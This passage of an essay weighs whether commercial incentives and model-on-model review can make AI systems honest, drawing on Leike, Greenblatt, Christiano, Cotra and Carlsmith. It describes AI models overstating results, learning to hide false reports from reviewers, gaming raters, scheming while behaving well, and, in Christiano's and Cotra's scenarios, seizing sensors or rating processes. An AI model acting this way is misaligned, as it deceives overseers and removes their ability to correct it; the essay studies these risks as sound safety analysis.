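Both optimists make important concessions. Leike says his team worked on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but made little progress, and he doesn't really know why. He calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. He writes that once people stop understanding what a model does, improving it will feel like raising a score on a test they can neither read nor fully trust. Garriga-Alonso begins by saying he is not fully convinced of his own thesis.

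Neither Leike nor Garriga-Alonso relies on the market. Leike credits alignment research and warns that the work has to continue. Garriga-Alonso thinks markets have worked remarkably well so far but lists their future effects among the dangers that worry him. So evidence that developers have made models more honest doesn't necessarily show that customers pushed developers to do it.

Some people who are more worried than Leike also accept that current models are fairly good. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most of them "pretty well aligned". The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), agrees that alignment improves as models become more capable, but doesn't think it improves fast enough to match the higher stakes. If a new model misbehaves half as often but can do four times as much damage each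 time, the expected harm doubles. Customers would still report, correctly in their own experience, that the product had improved.

### Models that check other models

If people can't judge a superhuman system, perhaps a slightly less capable system can. Garriga-Alonso proposes using each aligned model to help supervise and train its successor, so the checker would always be almost as capable as the system it checks. Developers could also use a rival's model as a checker, since it has no part in the work and may have learned different habits.

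Using several models to check reports helps less if they make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 30% of false reports and their errors are independent, only 2.7% of false reports get past all three. But if the same 20% of false reports get past every model, and each reviewer independently misses an eighth of the rest, each one still misses 30% on its own. Together they miss just over 20%, and adding reviewers can't bring that below 20%.

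A reader commenting on Leike's essay argues that this could undermine automated alignment research. Science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of one model, or a few closely related models, do most of the work in a field, they may all make the same error and fail to notice it. The reader also doubts that anyone could isolate the risky judgements and check only those. A model writing a new program decides what to plot, which patterns to mention and how to make the code readable, and small errors could enter at any of these points.

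Models from competing developers should share fewer errors, although those developers use similar data and training methods. Hörner and Onuchic's result on choosing between an expert and a quack also holds only if at least one of the two knows the truth.

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimates that purpose-built instructions and reviews resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one in the cases where he found the problems worst. The reviews helped even though write-ups sometimes misled the reviewers. He had to use his own judgement to design the instructions and reviews, and he expects a general method to do less well. He also noticed that reviewers seemed somewhat worse at judging a project when the agents working on it had been holding regular reviews of their own. He thinks the agents had in effect been making the work look better to reviewers, and that what impressed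 one reviewer tended to impress the next.

### Penalties that teach longer deceptions

Developers can penalise a deception in training once someone discovers it. The pessimists mainly fear that this works in the short term but gradually leaves only deceptions that nobody discovers.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, described the general problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that trial and error is good at achieving whatever people can measure quickly. It can reduce reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime, and make people feel better informed more easily than it can inform them. He expects people to notice when a measure stops serving its purpose, and to improve it. But he thinks this will work only "for a while", because finding and fixing bad measures will eventually become too complicated for people and pass to systems that are themselves pursuing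 something easy to measure.

Christiano's argument predicts a long record of successful corrections, including the repairs made to chatbots so far. The optimists' view predicts the same repairs, so the record is weak evidence for choosing between them.

His *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) follows the process step by step. Automated systems take over factories, finance and defence, and people come to judge them by results they can see. The early failures are obvious after the event:

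- A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the loss appears when the client tries to withdraw it.
- A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent quarterly results that bring in no revenue.
- In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the messages coming out of it, so that everything seems fine.

People respond sensibly by penalising the adviser once they discover the fraud, training on the corrected accounts and adding satellites to watch the city. The systems learn to make sure that nothing will look suspicious next year either. People then audit the auditors and install more cameras, and each round of repairs prevents real harm. But the world becomes too complicated for them to follow, and machines end up building and running the sensors. The only real aim of the systems that keep order is now to ensure that nobody reports a problem.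 They eventually do this by taking control of the sensors and stopping anyone who tries to intervene.

Christiano did not present this as the most likely future. In his story, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently than he expected, and the outcome is still worse than he expected. He put the story at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also left out the alignment research that people and their AI assistants would be doing in the meantime. He thought the story would be much less frightening if progress were slower, because people would have time to solve the problems.

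When developers penalise the false reports they discover, the model may learn to hide false reports, or it may just make fewer of the kind that developers discover. Suppose that of 100 false reports, a developer would discover 60 within a month, 30 more within a year, and 10 later or never. If it penalises those it discovers within a year and so eliminates 90% of them, 19 false reports remain, including all 10 that would go undiscovered for more than a year. The repair has worked well, but the share of these long-lasting reports has risen from 10% to 53%, even though the model hasn't learned to hide anything.

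The outcome is worse if some of the punished behaviour becomes longer-lasting instead of disappearing. If this happened in a quarter of the 81 removed cases, the number of long-lasting cases would triple from 10 to about 30. The total would still fall from 100 to about 39, so a developer could reasonably believe that things were improving. The studies of deployed models don't show how often punished behaviour changes in this way. METR has raised the possibility for future models but has not shown that it is happening.

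One reply is that even a very capable system would find it extremely difficult to hide every trace for years. Some deceptions would come to light, and companies that lost money by them would treat the AI like an employee caught falsifying accounts. This reply is fairly persuasive where the company bears the loss, but when outsiders bear it, the company has less reason to look for the cause. Its cheapest response is then to train against the deception that was discovered and carry on.

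Christiano writes in *What failure looks like* that if people become good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them about the largest. In that case, good market correction reduces the pressure to take the more expensive precautions that it cannot supply.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra considers a single powerful model that learns from human feedback on a wide variety of difficult tasks. As Greenblatt summarises her argument, the model learns to aim for work that looks good to the people who rate it. If it becomes capable enough, it may take control of the rating process by force and stop people from taking it back, because this secures a high rating more reliably than good work does. Current evidence concerns only models that overstate their results, which is a large step from seizing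 control.

Greenblatt explains in the Redwood Research essay how a commercial fix might bring that step closer. Customers dislike agents that stop early or oversell their work, so a developer may train its models on real customers' tasks and base the reward on what happened afterwards, which is the delayed ground truth that optimists recommend. The model would then earn a higher reward if its work succeeded, but also if it failed and nobody ever found out. Greenblatt fears that such training could teach models to care about outcomes over longer periods and to keep failures hidden for longer too.

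He also points out that companies choose among training methods by how the resulting models behave after release. This favours a model that cheats in training but not after release. Such a model could be harmless, and customers would be better off with it. But it could also be scheming, meaning that it behaves well for now to gain power for other ends, and the selection would favour it just as much.

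### Greenblatt's four routes to a commercial fix

Greenblatt accepts that companies will have to solve much of this problem to automate their own capabilities research. In what he describes as a fairly low-effort appendix to the Redwood Research essay, he sets out four ways they might do it. These methods differ greatly in how much they would help safety research.

1. Companies collect good data and labels for tasks that matter to capabilities research and are reasonably easy to verify. Safety research may improve little, except where it resembles ordinary machine-learning work.
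2. Companies organise their research around scores that are easy to check and train models to be extremely good at raising them. Safety work that is harder to check gains nothing.
3. Companies develop scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI output, for tasks on which people largely agree about what is good. Parts of safety research benefit, but not nearly enough to make it safe to hand the whole subject over to AI.
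4. Companies rely on general methods that make good behaviour on checked tasks carry over to unchecked ones. If the models are not scheming, this probably solves most or all of the problem. By default it does very little about models that are.

In the example of the 200 overstated jobs, better labels and easier scores give a t near zero for the hardest work, while general methods could bring t close to 1. All four could leave customers equally satisfied.

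Companies need only a method that makes their products and their own research work well enough. This favours the pessimist, because a company that can get this from better labels has no commercial reason to pay for honesty on questions nobody will check. But labels are expensive, and a company has to collect them again for each new kind of work. A general method could be cheaper in the long run, and a company might adopt it for that reason alone. The fixes found by Anthropic's automated researchers offer limited support for this. They carried over to unseen benchmarks, but only for failures that somebody could already score.

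Greenblatt concludes that commercial incentives don't solve the problem but "might help a bunch". He reasons that people will need AI to do very confusing conceptual work on its own, such as working out how to align systems far more capable than humans, and that the profit motive for such work is not strong. He is also unsure whether companies will pursue even their own commercial interests well.

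However, Greenblatt's definition of commercial incentives leaves out publicity, outside pressure, and the wish to recruit and keep employees who care about safety. Damage to reputation was probably decisive in several of the chatbot repairs. But it results mainly from failures that outsiders can recognise, so including it changes his conclusion least for the work that is hardest to check.

Neither Greenblatt nor Leike thinks the outcome is fixed. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Greenblatt has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could lower the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, and that the risk seems to depend a great deal on how hard people try. Leike likewise says that a problem can be solvable without having been solved yet. On both views, it matters who will pay for the effort. According to the notes to an October 2025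 podcast interview with Cotra, AI companies planned to use their models for alignment and security work once progress became very fast. None had committed a particular share of that labour, and competition would at the same time be pushing them to use it on capabilities.

### Research with feedback and research without it

Leike has a plan that would spare people from judging superhuman work directly. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that they only need to build a system that is about as good as human alignment researchers and that they trust to do the research well. They can understand that system's work because it is within their expertise. If people could have learned to align a superintelligence, the system can learn it too, and much faster. Carlsmith favours the same intermediate goal and argues that it can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence from the start.

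The plan replaces a question about superhuman systems with the question of whether people can recognise good alignment research from a human-level system. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

In "number-go-up" research, people ask whether a precise score has improved. Much of the work on AI capabilities is of this kind, and so were the experiments in which Anthropic's automated researchers reduced known failures. In normal science, people ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether it makes new, testable predictions. Carlsmith also puts mathematics in this category, because its methods of checking are so strong. Conceptual research cannot be settled by experiment or proof, so people must evaluate it by thinking about it. His examples include philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where he finds a much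 weaker record of agreement and clear progress.

A lot of alignment research is normal science. Researchers can test whether a monitor catches planted sabotage, how honesty training on easy questions affects answers to hard ones, or whether a probe finds lies its makers know about. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating this work, but less so about conceptual questions, such as whether evidence from present models would still apply to a superintelligence. He thinks automated experiments could help with these questions indirectly, by testing and improving the methods people use to judge what they can't check.

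Leike's examples of measurable alignment research include a score called performance gap recovered, which shows how well a capable model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the capable model would get 90% if trained on correct answers. If the model gets 81% after training on the supervisor's flawed answers, it has recovered (81 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 70%, of the gap. This gives automated researchers a clear number to improve, but someone must know the correct answers to calculate it. Researchers can therefore measure how well a method works only on questions they can already mark, and must assume that it works similarly on the others.

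Some parts of research, such as choosing which question to pursue, remain a matter of taste. Leike observes that these decisions take up only a very small fraction of his team's time, and suggests that automated researchers could try many ideas, filter the results and replicate the most interesting ones. But the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did nearly all the research work competently, but expert reviewers rejected their papers mainly because of a few bad judgements.

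Those agents had not misrepresented their results either, and Wei Dai raised a related objection in a comment on Greenblatt's essay. He distinguishes models that don't try hard enough from models that try but aren't good enough. People notice lack of effort even on fairly easy tasks, so developers may well fix it. The models would then seem well aligned but still fail at the hardest alignment problems, producing solutions "that look good to humans and themselves". Dai suspects that this could be more dangerous because it is less visible.

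Most of the promising tools would miss a failure that the agent itself doesn't recognize. A lie detector would find no lie, a program that compares the agent's report with its records would find that they agree, and an agent asked whether it had really solved the problem would sincerely say yes. Greenblatt's essay allows for this case. He expects a period, which he nicknames "Slopolis", in which very capable AI does poor work that looks good, possibly without knowing that it is poor.

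An honest mistake is easier to catch than one designed to get past a reviewer, but many attempts at a hard problem can still produce a misleading answer. Suppose that one proposed solution in 100 is correct, that reviewers always accept a correct one, and that they mistakenly accept 5% of the others. From 100 proposals they will accept the correct one and about five wrong ones, so an accepted solution has only a 17% chance of being right. Trying 10,000 proposals instead of 100 would not change that chance. If reviewers mistakenly accepted only 0.5%, it would rise to 67%. Experiments can provide that kind of improvement in normal science, because a wrong idea tends to fail when tested. In conceptual research, a second reviewer who finds the same argument convincing may add very little evidence that it is correct.
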